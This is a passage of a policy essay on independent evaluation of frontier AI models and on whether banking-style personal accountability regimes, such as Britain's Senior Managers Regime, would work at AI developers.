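| OpenAI's models and hacking | The models throughout development | UK AISI ran the models itself, on a network it had designed |

The review in the second row was openly lightweight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. It also listed the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two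 companies have a partnership built around selling Anthropic's models to large companies.

All of this access is voluntary. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK institute, which had never happened before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A month earlier, the institute had published an embarrassing report on Mythos 5. The two events may be unrelated, but a developer that can skip a tester has the same power over the tester that the Gujarat plants had over their auditors.

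### The case for letting builders judge

Defenders of letting the builder judge the risk argue that the builder knows its product best. Anthropic could trace its models' behaviour back through the training data, while METR, with far better access than most outsiders get, could only estimate the research speed-up as a factor between 1.1 and 2.9. The FAA delegated work to Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers understood its aircraft better than the government's did. Delegation also has a good safety record, which the MAX crashes tend to overshadow. From early 2009 until the first MAX crash in October 2018, one passenger died in an accident on a large American airline.

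Outsiders can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An evaluator that wants access to a company's future models has a reason to judge its current ones leniently. Few people can evaluate advanced AI, and many of them have worked for a developer or might like to. Evaluators that are independent of the company may not be neutral either, since a nonprofit that exists to find dangers may attract more attention and money when it finds some.

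Outside review also causes delay. METR's took 11 weeks, which is longer than the two months the extra protections would take in the release case and far longer than the nine days before launch. If every model had to wait for a review like that, developers would be testing one model while finishing the next, and those that skipped the review would pull ahead. OpenAI gave a similar reason, the difficulty of coordinating safety work at speed, when it placed its safety teams under research in July.

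Studies of banks that had to appoint risk officers also support the case for letting builders judge the risk, because having a separate risk officer didn't reliably make those banks safer.

These are good arguments against giving outsiders the whole job, but much weaker ones for letting the builder choose who checks its work. The auditors in Gujarat had the same knowledge under both systems, and truthful reporting didn't require a slower audit. Capture also results partly from how outsiders get their work, since a tester the company can't drop has less reason to please it.

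### Which kinds of separation help

The evidence is strongest for having someone other than the builder choose and pay the checker, and for having someone recheck a random sample of the results. Builders can still run the tests. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities, and its staff have unintentionally slanted three of them. An outsider who reruns two at random has a 53% chance of picking at least one of the slanted tests. The developer doesn't know in advance which two will be rerun, so it has a reason to take care with all ten, and rerunning two might take days instead of weeks.

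The outsider would still have to choose how to run the tests. If the evaluators gave the model one attempt at each task and the outsider does the same, the score will be near 57% again. A useful recheck gives the model more attempts, better tools and more time, so outside testers need engineers as good as the developer's.

Columbia supports a different kind of separation, in which somebody with no responsibility for the launch date controls the thresholds and any exceptions to them. Columbia is a single case, and 22 flights are too few to evaluate the reform that followed. Still, this separation takes very little time, because the decisions about margins come months before a launch.

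The 737 MAX case suggests that a builder's own experts need a protected way to reach the outside assessor, and that the company should have to report bad results to that assessor. People at Boeing had doubts about MCAS in 2016, and the regulator could have acted on them with the engineers it already had, if it had known about them.

There is little support for weaker safeguards against this conflict of interest. Disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it and may make it worse. Reviewers who see only the company's own report can test its reasoning but have to accept its evidence, and an independent-sounding title adds nothing if the person holding it sees only what the builder sends.

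Copying Gujarat's scheme in full would mean charging developers a levy and having a regulator assign the evaluators. Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them at random, but only a handful of organisations can test an advanced model properly. The same few evaluators would keep testing the same few companies' models, and a regulator would probably have to pay to train more evaluators before random assignment made much difference.

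## What personal accountability regimes have achieved

An outside checker can catch a slanted judgement only after someone has made it. Personal accountability, if it works at all, works earlier, because a person who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take more care over it. Companies rely on that effect whichever executive they choose to own a risk, and the choice matters much less if naming someone doesn't change what that person does.

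Most of the evidence about the British and Australian regimes is opinion that regulators and academics collected from people in banking. Some evidence covers behaviour, such as how often firms discipline their managers and regulators punish them. Very few studies have measured whether personal liability makes banks safer, and the best of them is about nineteenth-century laws.

### The 2020 evaluation

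The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers about the Senior Managers Regime in early 2020, and 120 replied. In each firm, the senior manager in charge of introducing the regime answered one set of questions, and the staff who ran it answered another. Of the senior managers, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did staff at 96% of firms.

These managers had more reason than most to say so, because they were assessing a project they had led and replying to a regulator with power over their firms. The PRA conceded that a regulator should be cautious about a survey of the firms it regulates. The question was also about the industry as a whole. When the PRA asked the same managers about their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, 83% reported an improvement and 14% reported no change.

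In a few more concrete answers, firms described better handovers between managers, clearer responsibilities for the board, and better training in compliance and ethics. These gains are modest and plausible, although firms might have made some of them only because the rules required them.

The PRA also surveyed its own supervisors in 2019, and about 70% said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. They too have an interest in saying the regime works, but nearly a third didn't say it had helped. Supervisors also said they increasingly wrote to firms after important meetings to ask which senior manager would deal with each risk they had found. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for its priorities.

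The evaluation cites one survey that the regulator didn't run. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks employees each year whether senior leaders in their organisation take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. In 2019, 66% agreed, up from 58% in 2016. Employees have little reason to flatter their bosses, so the rise is stronger evidence than the 94%. But the regime started in 2016, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The survey also covered more and more employees over those years, and the scandals that followed the financial crisis were receding.

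### Interviews in Australia and Britain

Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh made the most careful study of how a regime changes what executives do, *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023). They combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations under Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime, and concluded that executives felt more accountable and therefore managed risk more actively and diligently.

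Their explanation, drawn from psychology, is that people who expect someone to evaluate their decisions search for more information and try to anticipate objections, so they rely less on quick intuition. Laboratory experiments support this, within limits. In a 1999 review of the experiments, which Sheedy's slides about the study cite, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn about it before they have formed a view, and when the audience cares how they reached the decision. People who have already committed to a decision tend to put the extra effort into defending it.

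The reasonable steps standard is the helpful kind of accountability because it is based on how a manager reached a decision. But a manager who first thinks about reasonable steps after the launch will probably spend the time assembling documents to defend the decision.

An earlier article, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), gives a fuller account of the interviews. Bankers said that problems got solved because someone was clearly responsible for solving them. Committees were less prone to groupthink, since members knew that individuals would answer for the outcome. Senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more often, and directors found it easier to see whom to question. Banks that adopted the regime enthusiastically improved more than those that didn't, though they may have been better run to begin with.

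The choice of interviewees limits this evidence. Sheedy's slides describe all 41 as executives in risk, compliance and assurance, and only 18 of them were "accountable persons" under the law. The regime gave people in those jobs more influence, which they reported as one of its benefits. Their answers are still informative because they were well placed to notice whether the business had begun to listen to them, but 41 heads of lending might have answered differently.

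Timing is a bigger problem, because the regime's effect is hard to separate from that of the scandals around it. Australia introduced the regime in mid-2018, while a royal commission was exposing misconduct at the country's banks in public hearings. In late 2019, a scandal over money laundering controls at the bank Westpac led its chief executive and chairman to leave. Other banks then reviewed their own controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh argues that the regime amplified this reaction, because executives who saw their peers suffer knew they were personally exposed too. This is plausible, but nobody can tell from the interviews how much the banks would have spent after the scandal anyway. Canestrari-Soh also warns that the effect may fade as people forget the scandals.

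British interviewees were more divided. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry about eight years after the regime began. Some said managers had become more conscientious and professional and kept clearer records of their decisions. Others described managers who hired lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. The British interviews took place long after the scandals that produced the regime, so they may give a better idea of its lasting effects than the early Australian ones.

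### Discipline and pay

Firms must notify the regulators when they formally warn, suspend or dismiss someone, or cut their pay, for breaking the conduct rules. In the roughly four and a half years to October 2020, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers. There were about 7,850 senior manager posts, so this was roughly one notification for every 2,200 years served in a post. Firms also sent 104 notifications about the larger group of certified staff below that level.

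The number of notifications could be low because managers behaved well, or because firms preferred not to discipline them or not to report the discipline. The PRA found it hard to say how many would be appropriate but thought the total looked modest.

Its figures on pay suggest that good behaviour doesn't fully explain the low number of notifications. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they cut a responsible individual's bonus or other variable pay, more than three times the 120 notifications. The periods differ, and a firm can cut a bonus after a bad result without finding that anyone broke a conduct rule. Still, some of those cuts probably should have led to notifications that the PRA never received.

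The pay cuts show that firms will make individuals bear some of the cost of a failure. But the PRA couldn't tell whether the Senior Managers Regime had added anything to the older rules on deferred pay, so the cuts don't show that the regime caused this.

The regime may screen out some unsuitable candidates before they are appointed. In the year to September 2020, firms made 1,360 applications to appoint senior managers and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but a firm can withdraw an application when it expects a rejection. Regulators may have kept out some of the 98 candidates this way, without publicity, while others may have taken another job. The PRA published no breakdown of the reasons.

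### Twenty-eight cases closed, two with action

The FCA handles most investigations of senior managers. According to the FCA, it had opened 34 investigations involving at least one senior manager by September 2020. By then the regime covered 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, 546 insurers and about 48,000 other firms, although most of those firms had joined only in December 2019.

The FCA then opened fewer new cases. Portfolio Adviser's *65% of SMCR investigations still open* reports that it had opened six in 2021 by mid-November, fewer than half as many as in each of the three previous years. Only two cases had led to penalties since 2016. Financial Reporter's undated *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* counts 64 investigations and one enforcement action by the FCA.

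The FCA and the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) give figures for the next three years:

| | Senior manager investigations opened | Senior manager investigations closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 | 10 |
| 2024, part of the year | 1 | 16 |

HSF Kramer found that the FCA had taken action in only two senior manager cases since 2022 and had closed 28 without action. In 2022, the FCA opened one senior manager investigation for roughly every 4,000 firms in the regime. Managers are therefore unlikely to be fined, though a years-long investigation may be unpleasant enough to deter them even if it ends without action.

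Press reports of punished executives can make it seem that the Senior Managers Regime is enforced more often than it is. The Simmons & Simmons round-up for early 2026 lists several penalties, including a fine of just over £2 million and a ban for Darren Reynolds, who had dishonestly arranged for himself and other advisers to receive prohibited commissions. Reynolds held his posts under the system that the regime replaced, as did Kasim Garipoglu, a chief executive whom the FCA banned for encouraging staff to ignore compliance. Two former finance directors of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed, paid fines under market abuse rules for misleading investors. None of these cases tested the duty to take reasonable steps.

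Critics see the record as a failure. Susan Hawley, who runs the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, said the FCA was "still dropping the ball", according to City A.M.'s *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. Defenders reply that the regime's purpose is to prevent misconduct, so a regulator that rarely has to punish anyone may be succeeding. Hickman and Brener's interviewees were split between these views.

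The defence is less convincing because the failures that senior managers are supposed to prevent have not become rare. According to Simmons & Simmons, the FCA opened 23 enforcement operations between June and December 2025, of which twelve concerned authorised firms and six concerned individuals only. The subjects included weak controls on financial crime, mishandled insurance claims, and systems that left customers unable to get access. Nobody knows how many failures there would have been without the regime, but there have certainly been enough to produce more than a handful of cases against managers.

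The PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for its supervisors, and Hickman and Brener's interviewees found the PRA more consistently engaged than the FCA, which they criticised as understaffed and inexperienced. If firms respond mostly to a supervisor repeatedly asking the same named person the same question, counting fines will miss most of the regime's effect.

### TSB's failed migration

The case of Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, is the clearest example of what "reasonable steps" means for technology. When the Spanish group Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, the bank was still running on systems rented from its previous owner, Lloyds. TSB planned to move its customers to a new platform, which SABIS, a Sabadell technology company, would build and run with many subcontractors.

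Abarca was a senior manager under the regime, responsible for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules and in particular for its relationship with SABIS. The bank therefore had one named person responsible for the most important supplier on its riskiest project, as the regime is meant to ensure.

TSB moved its data to a new platform in April 2018. The data moved successfully, but the platform then ran into problems (Jones, 2023, *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures*). Customers couldn't get into their accounts online, and some saw other people's. The failure affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service (Financial Planning Today, *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*). TSB paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 the PRA and the FCA fined the bank a total of £48.65 million.

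The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, having reduced the penalty by 30% from £116,600 because he agreed to settle (*Final Notice*, 2023). He had broken the conduct rule on reasonable steps, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2023).

The case against Abarca rested on his oversight of SABIS and didn't depend on any mistake in the software. Eight weeks before the migration, TSB had still not made sure that SABIS had a complete system for managing its own suppliers, or one that complied with TSB's outsourcing policy. SABIS acknowledged a gap in its controls that was proving difficult to close, and the two companies hadn't fully closed it when the migration went ahead, according to The Stack. Abarca also failed to ensure that TSB got enough assurance from SABIS, according to City A.M.'s *TSB Bank's ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*.

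A reasonable step here would have been to ask SABIS for proof that its subcontractors were ready, and to tell the board if the proof didn't arrive. A manager can do this without understanding the code, just as a manager can have experienced handlers check a claims tool's decisions. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal examined the PRA's reasoning. The PRA had said in 2020 that new cases would give managers legal precedents, but a settlement sets a weak precedent.

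The case is discouraging evidence on whether personal liability deters. The breach the PRA identified ran from 7 March 2016, the day the regime began, until the weekend of the migration. For two years Abarca knew that he could be personally liable, and he still didn't get the assurance. One failure proves little, since nobody hears about the migrations that went well because a worried manager delayed them. But this case had about as clear an owner and as obvious a risk as a regulator could find.

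The punishment was also late and small. It came almost exactly five years after the migration and more than three years after Abarca had left the bank, and the bank's fine was about 600 times larger than his. When the regulators fined the bank and Abarca, they did not fine Paul Pester, who was TSB's chief executive during the migration and resigned in September 2018. The decision to move customers over in that way had gone through the board, which gives some support to the view that technology executives take the blame for collective decisions. The PRA would answer that it punished Abarca for his own omission, and supervising SABIS was plainly his job.

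### Jes Staley

Regulators acted twice against Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In 2018 they fined him about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising an appointment at the bank. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000.

The second case was about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In October 2019, Barclays told the FCA in a letter Staley had approved that he and Epstein were not close and had last been in contact well before he joined the bank. The FCA concluded that this was misleading. It decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts in finance. Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which upheld the ban in June 2025 but reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

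The Staley cases show that a regulator can end the career of the head of a very large bank, which would have surprised the parliamentary commission of 2013, but neither case was about how Barclays managed its risks. The second concerned a false statement in a letter, which is much easier to prove than a failure to take reasonable steps, and it still took more than five years.

### Studies that measured risk

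*For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, uses old marriage laws to test whether liability makes bankers more careful. It covers banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old law, a husband's creditors could seize much of the property that his wife had brought to the marriage. The states then protected wives' property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two men running similar banks could therefore lose very different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

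The researchers found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws took more risk. These banks borrowed more relative to their capital, and more often broke lending rules and rolled over bad loans to avoid admitting a loss. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. The effect was strongest where the wives were relatively wealthy. The researchers found no sign that the extra risk brought counties more investment.

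This is much better evidence than any survey, because it measures losses and because bankers rarely choose a wedding date with bank regulation in mind. Bankers who married later would also have been younger on average, which might explain some of the risk-taking. But youth alone wouldn't explain why the wife's wealth mattered so much. Liability would, since the law protected more money when the wife was wealthier.

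Liability in New England was very different from what modern regulators impose. A banker there could lose the family's property when the bank failed, and nobody had to prove that he had done anything wrong. Abarca, by contrast, lost £81,620 after a five-year investigation. Deferred pay is the modern tool closest to the old liability, since a firm can cut it quickly after a bad result. The study therefore gives more support to putting executives' own money at risk than to naming them on a responsibilities map.

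Making shareholders liable doesn't always reduce risk. Haelim Anderson, Daniel Barth and Dong Beom Choi studied rules that made the shareholders of some American banks pay in extra money to compensate depositors if the bank failed. They found no evidence that this reduced risk before the Great Depression. They suggest that depositors who felt protected watched their banks less closely, which offset the shareholders' greater caution. Shareholders don't run banks, though, so this is weaker evidence about managers than the New England study.

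British regulators have not produced a comparable result for their own regime. The PRA's evaluation didn't compare losses or failures before and after 2016. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret because banks were also raising more capital and separating their retail arms from their trading businesses in those years, and Britain was leaving the European Union. It would be better to compare banks, which joined the regime in 2016, with insurers, which joined fully in December 2018, though the two industries face different risks.

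Serious failures are also rare, so any effect is hard to detect. If 1% of the 811 banks, building societies and credit unions had a serious failure each year, and the regime prevented a third of them, there would be about 24 failures in the three years before it and 16 in the three years after. Even if the regime had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear by chance about one time in four. So the lack of a measured effect in Britain is no reason to think there wasn't one.

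### Paperwork and defensive decisions

According to Canestrari-Soh, bankers interviewed in Australia complained most often about the extra work of keeping records to show they had taken reasonable steps. In Britain, half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some blamed unclear expectations about what they had to document.

Making managers more cautious was partly the aim, after a crisis that reckless lending helped to cause. But caution does harm when managers avoid decisions that would benefit customers, or ask a committee or a lawyer to share the blame. The PRA's survey gives some reassurance about sharing blame, because 93% of firms said that people at the right level of seniority were still making decisions. Hickman and Brener's interviewees did describe a "cover your back" mentality, but interviews can't show how common it is. No one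 has counted the useful products that nervous managers turned down, and the managers may not remember them as losses.

Some of the same paperwork is also useful. A manager who has to write down why a supplier is ready may discover while writing that there is no evidence. This benefit depends on writing the record before the decision, because a record that lawyers assemble afterwards protects the manager but doesn't help the customer.

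### Do good candidates stay away?

In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the UK's accountability regime had not made it difficult to fill senior manager posts. Australian interviewees also reported few problems with recruiting. Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear much the same in Britain, and found no support for stories of candidates demanding "danger money". They did hear that the regime put some people off, especially from non-executive posts, and that slow approvals caused trouble for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries.

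A few firms in the PRA's survey struggled to fill the operations chief role because its responsibilities were so broad, and they had similar trouble with the chief risk officer role. Others found it hard to recruit from information technology and digital services, though the PRA partly attributed this to general demand for those skills.

Surveys of employers may understate how much personal accountability deters candidates, because a firm can't easily tell who decided not to apply. Lakshmi Naaraayanan and Kasper Nielsen's paper, *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?* (2021), instead examines what people did in India after a change in company law exposed outside directors to more personal liability for misconduct at their firms. They found that the change deterred people from serving, and more so at firms with a higher risk of lawsuits and regulatory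 trouble, which most need good outside directors.

Independent directors are easier to scare off than executives because they earn modest fees, see the company a few times a year and can be liable for things they had little chance to prevent. A bank's operations chief earns far more and has real control, so the Indian result probably overstates the effect on the people the British regime mostly covers. The result is still a reason for concern about non-executives, and it agrees with what Hickman and Brener heard.

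The number of senior manager roles in Britain fell by more than 7,000 between 2021 and August 2025, according to FCA data that Simmons & Simmons describe. The number of holders aged 25 to 34 fell by almost 35%, while the number aged 65 or over rose by 1,000. The data can't show why. Younger people may be avoiding the liability, but firms may also have merged, closed or given the roles to more experienced staff, as regulators had asked them to with some compliance posts.

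### Britain trims the regime

The British government decided that the regime costs too much, and in July 2025 it proposed to cut the burden. The government and the regulators aim to halve it. The Bank of England announced the first changes in *FCA and PRA cut senior manager regime red tape* (2025), and the regulators finalised them in April 2026. Firms now have up to 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement after an unexpected vacancy, and no longer need to certify one person several times for overlapping jobs. The regulators also raised the size thresholds for the strictest rules by 30%, according to Brusnahan's *FCA and PRA streamline and simplify senior managers regime*.

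Much larger cuts may follow. On 22 October 2026, the regulators proposed to abolish the Certification Regime, the yearly fitness checks on some staff below senior manager level. About 139,000 people hold certificates, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of seeking approval first. The FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year, or 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime, which implies that they now spend about £430 million a year.

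Whether that is good value depends on how many failures the abolished parts prevent, which nobody has measured. TSB put the cost of its migration failure at about £330 million in 2018. At that cost, the annual checks and other requirements would have to prevent one such failure about every 17 months to pay for themselves, not counting the harm to customers that the bank never compensated. Certifying junior staff seems unlikely to prevent failures that often, particularly since TSB's happened at a level the reforms leave mostly alone. Senior managers, including those whom the regulators would no longer approve in advance, would keep their conduct rules and their duty of responsibility.

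Firms also judged certification differently depending on what they were asked. In the PRA's 2020 survey, 86% said it was always or mostly effective at improving behaviour below senior manager level. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that a large majority of the 58 respondents to a consultation wanted certification removed from statute, and several called it a formality. The two groups weren't the same, and a scheme can be useful but badly designed. But firms had no reason to criticise the scheme to their regulator in 2020, and a good reason to criticise it when the government offered to remove it. Reluctance to criticise the regulator's rules may also have inflated the 94% who praised the wider regime in the 2020 survey.

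Industry groups want the government to go further or faster. TheCityUK's *Our response to the HM Treasury* (2025) argued that the first proposals were not ambitious enough to halve the cost. Recamara's *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, has called for quicker implementation. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned that letting firms vet their own appointments could let in "bad apples". Their concern is justified if some of the 98 applications that firms withdrew in 2020 were in effect rejections. The FCA acknowledges that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, which raises risk.

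The regulators plan to settle the rules in the first half of 2027 and introduce them in the second, if Parliament passes the necessary law. The same package would remove much of the evidence researchers would need to compare misconduct before and after the change. For most staff below senior manager level, firms would report a disciplinary case only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and could take up to 14 months to report it, so the number of reported cases would fall even if behaviour got worse.

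## Whether such a regime would work at AI companies

Britain can halve the cost of its accountability regime without losing much control over banks, because the regime relies on older powers. Banks need a licence, supervisors regularly question their managers, and regulators could ban people from finance long before the regime began in 2016. AI developers face almost none of these controls. A law naming a responsible executive at each developer would therefore be weaker than the British regime, even if it copied the wording.

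### What the banking regimes rely on

British regulators can approve or refuse a bank's senior appointments because the bank needs their permission to operate, whereas an AI developer can appoint a research chief without a regulator's approval. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. The approach that has emerged in the United States is closer to approving models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. A regulator with that power could refuse a model but would have no say over who ran the tests. It could still require a named officer as a condition of approval, which would introduce personal accountability without a separate licence for individuals.

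Supervisors give the British regime much of its force by asking the same named manager the same question until they get an answer. Officials who deal with AI developers mostly examine models. The UK AI Security Institute tests models but does not supervise anyone, and Anthropic released one model this year without submitting it first. OpenAI is a partial exception, since its senior staff must be available to California's Attorney General every quarter. The White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, so contact will increase. But an auditor hired by the developer is not a supervisor, as the plants in Gujarat showed.

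A ban works in finance because licensed firms have to check whom they appoint. AI companies have no such duty, so if a board dismissed its research chief for recklessness, the chief could join a competitor or raise money for a new company within weeks. American courts can bar people from running listed companies after securities fraud, but those bans punish lying to investors, not careless testing.

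Deferred pay would be the easiest part to copy. Executives at AI developers hold much of their wealth in shares, and a board could, without any new law, write into their contracts that it may cancel some of those shares after a reckless release. Ordinary share awards depend mainly on staying at the company for a few years, so an executive can collect them in full before anyone discovers what a model can do.

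AI developers have only partly agreed on standards of care. They don't yet agree on how many attempts a model should get in a dangerous-capability test or how wide a safety margin should be, so a regulator would struggle to show what a competent research chief would have done. CSIS sees signs of a consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and put them into practice, but this covers the frameworks' format more than their content. Some steps don't depend on scientific agreement, such as testing the version that will ship, recording every rerun with its reason, and passing the evaluators' objections to the board. A regulator could fairly punish a research chief for skipping these today.

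### Who answers under the AI laws

The European Union's rules cover a company's internal organisation in the most detail. Its AI Act puts duties on the providers of models, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. The Code's commitment on allocating responsibility separates the owners of a risk from the people who monitor them, and also covers oversight of the most serious risks and independent assurance. A signatory promises the people in all these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describes the arrangement in the framework it gives the Commission.

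Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to provide most of what a British responsibilities map contains. EU officials can look up which post is responsible for a risk, but they can't reject or fine the person who holds that post. Meta refused to sign the code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General enforces it with a civil penalty on the company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The framework has to cover internal governance but doesn't have to name anyone. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have come closer to personal accountability by requiring developers to put senior staff in charge of following their safety protocols and to file a yearly compliance statement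 signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, mainly objecting that it covered only the largest models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main difference is the enforcer. The act creates a rule-making office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Developers will have to tell the department who they are and, if privately held, who owns them. They must also pay a share of its costs and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

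According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office and the state's Attorney General will enforce the act against large developers, so the company again pays the penalty. But the department's cybersecurity rules already require a bank's highest-ranking executive and its security chief to sign a yearly statement about compliance. The new office could propose something similar for AI, though developers might dispute whether the act allows it.

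Illinois has become the third state with a law of this type. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends all three laws by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good argument against writing a test score into a statute but a poor one against requiring a named executive, because a rule about who signs doesn't go out of date when the models improve.

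Congress has three main proposals before it, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues:

| Proposal | Main features | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | The developer |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model | The developer |
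| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy), a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, limits on the pace of development | The developer, which would also be liable for unintended actions its models take against others |

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and emergency power to stop a model. Neither they nor Hashim and colleagues mention a penalty for an individual executive. Campaigners haven't made it a priority either. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations sent the Senate their minimum demands, which included government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go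 further, but not personal liability.

The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most for personal accountability, because its evaluators would work alongside the people who make the decisions. An evaluator who sees the research chief every week can learn whether the testers are getting enough time. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also asked for regulation of companies and models. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Between June and November, Anthropic circulated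 a less demanding draft bill, which leaked. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

An older Anthropic proposal for transparency rules would have required each covered company to name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework and to confirm, before deploying a model, that it had implemented the framework. California and New York adopted much the same approach to frameworks but left out the officer. The officer's role would have been narrower than the title suggests, since it concerned compliance with the framework. In the release case, the officer could honestly confirm that the company had followed its framework, because 57 is below the limit of 60.

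Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, federal law will require its chief executive and finance chief to personally certify its financial reports, and either could go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Nobody has to sign a comparable certificate about a safety evaluation.

### AI companies that become financial firms

The British regime may reach some AI companies without any new law. On 24 November the FCA said that companies offering AI agents to consumers may need its authorisation. An agent that only provides information may not need it, but if the agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the company has to work out which of those activities need approval (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). This applies even if the company calls itself a technology provider, and the FCA says it will step in if necessary.

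A product can also start to need authorisation after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that first presents financial information and later gains functions that need authorisation. If a developer's assistant compared investment funds in January and started buying them for customers in June, the developer would probably set up an authorised British subsidiary. The subsidiary's chief executive would become a senior manager with a duty to take reasonable steps. If customers then lost money because nobody had tested the purchasing feature, the FCA could act against the chief executive.

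Applying the Senior Managers Regime to an AI company's British financial subsidiary would test it only narrowly. Firms that hold only a payments licence have traditionally been outside the regime, so a company whose agent only pays bills might not be covered. The regime would cover the subsidiary's financial business, but the research chief in San Francisco would decide how to train and test the underlying model. At the largest firms, British rules can make some parent company executives senior managers, but only because of their influence over the British business. The regime would not address harms outside finance, such as the model helping someone make a weapon.

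### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a research chief's shares will be worth $250 million if a model ships on time and $200 million if it ships two months late, a large gap but a possible one shortly before a stock market listing. If shipping on time is reckless, there is a one in ten chance that the chief will be caught and penalised. A chief who cares only about the average result will be careful if the penalty multiplied by its probability exceeds the $50 million gain, so the penalty must be more than $500 million. That is twice what the chief owns, so no regulator could collect it.

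One in ten may be too high. Since 2022 the FCA has taken action in two senior manager cases and closed 28 without action, a rate of one in 15. At that rate the fine would have to exceed $750 million. Many of the 28 had presumably done nothing wrong, so the rate for reckless managers is probably higher, but the FCA first has to discover the recklessness.

Other penalties compare as follows, assuming that a ban costs the executive ten years in a job that pays $15 million a year:

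| Penalty | Loss if imposed | Average loss at one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A fine as large as the one for TSB's technology chief | About $100,000 | About $10,000 |
| Losing the gain from this launch | $50 million | $5 million |
| Losing all the shares | $250 million | $25 million |
| A ten-year ban | $150 million | $15 million |
| Losing the shares and a ten-year ban | $400 million | $40 million |

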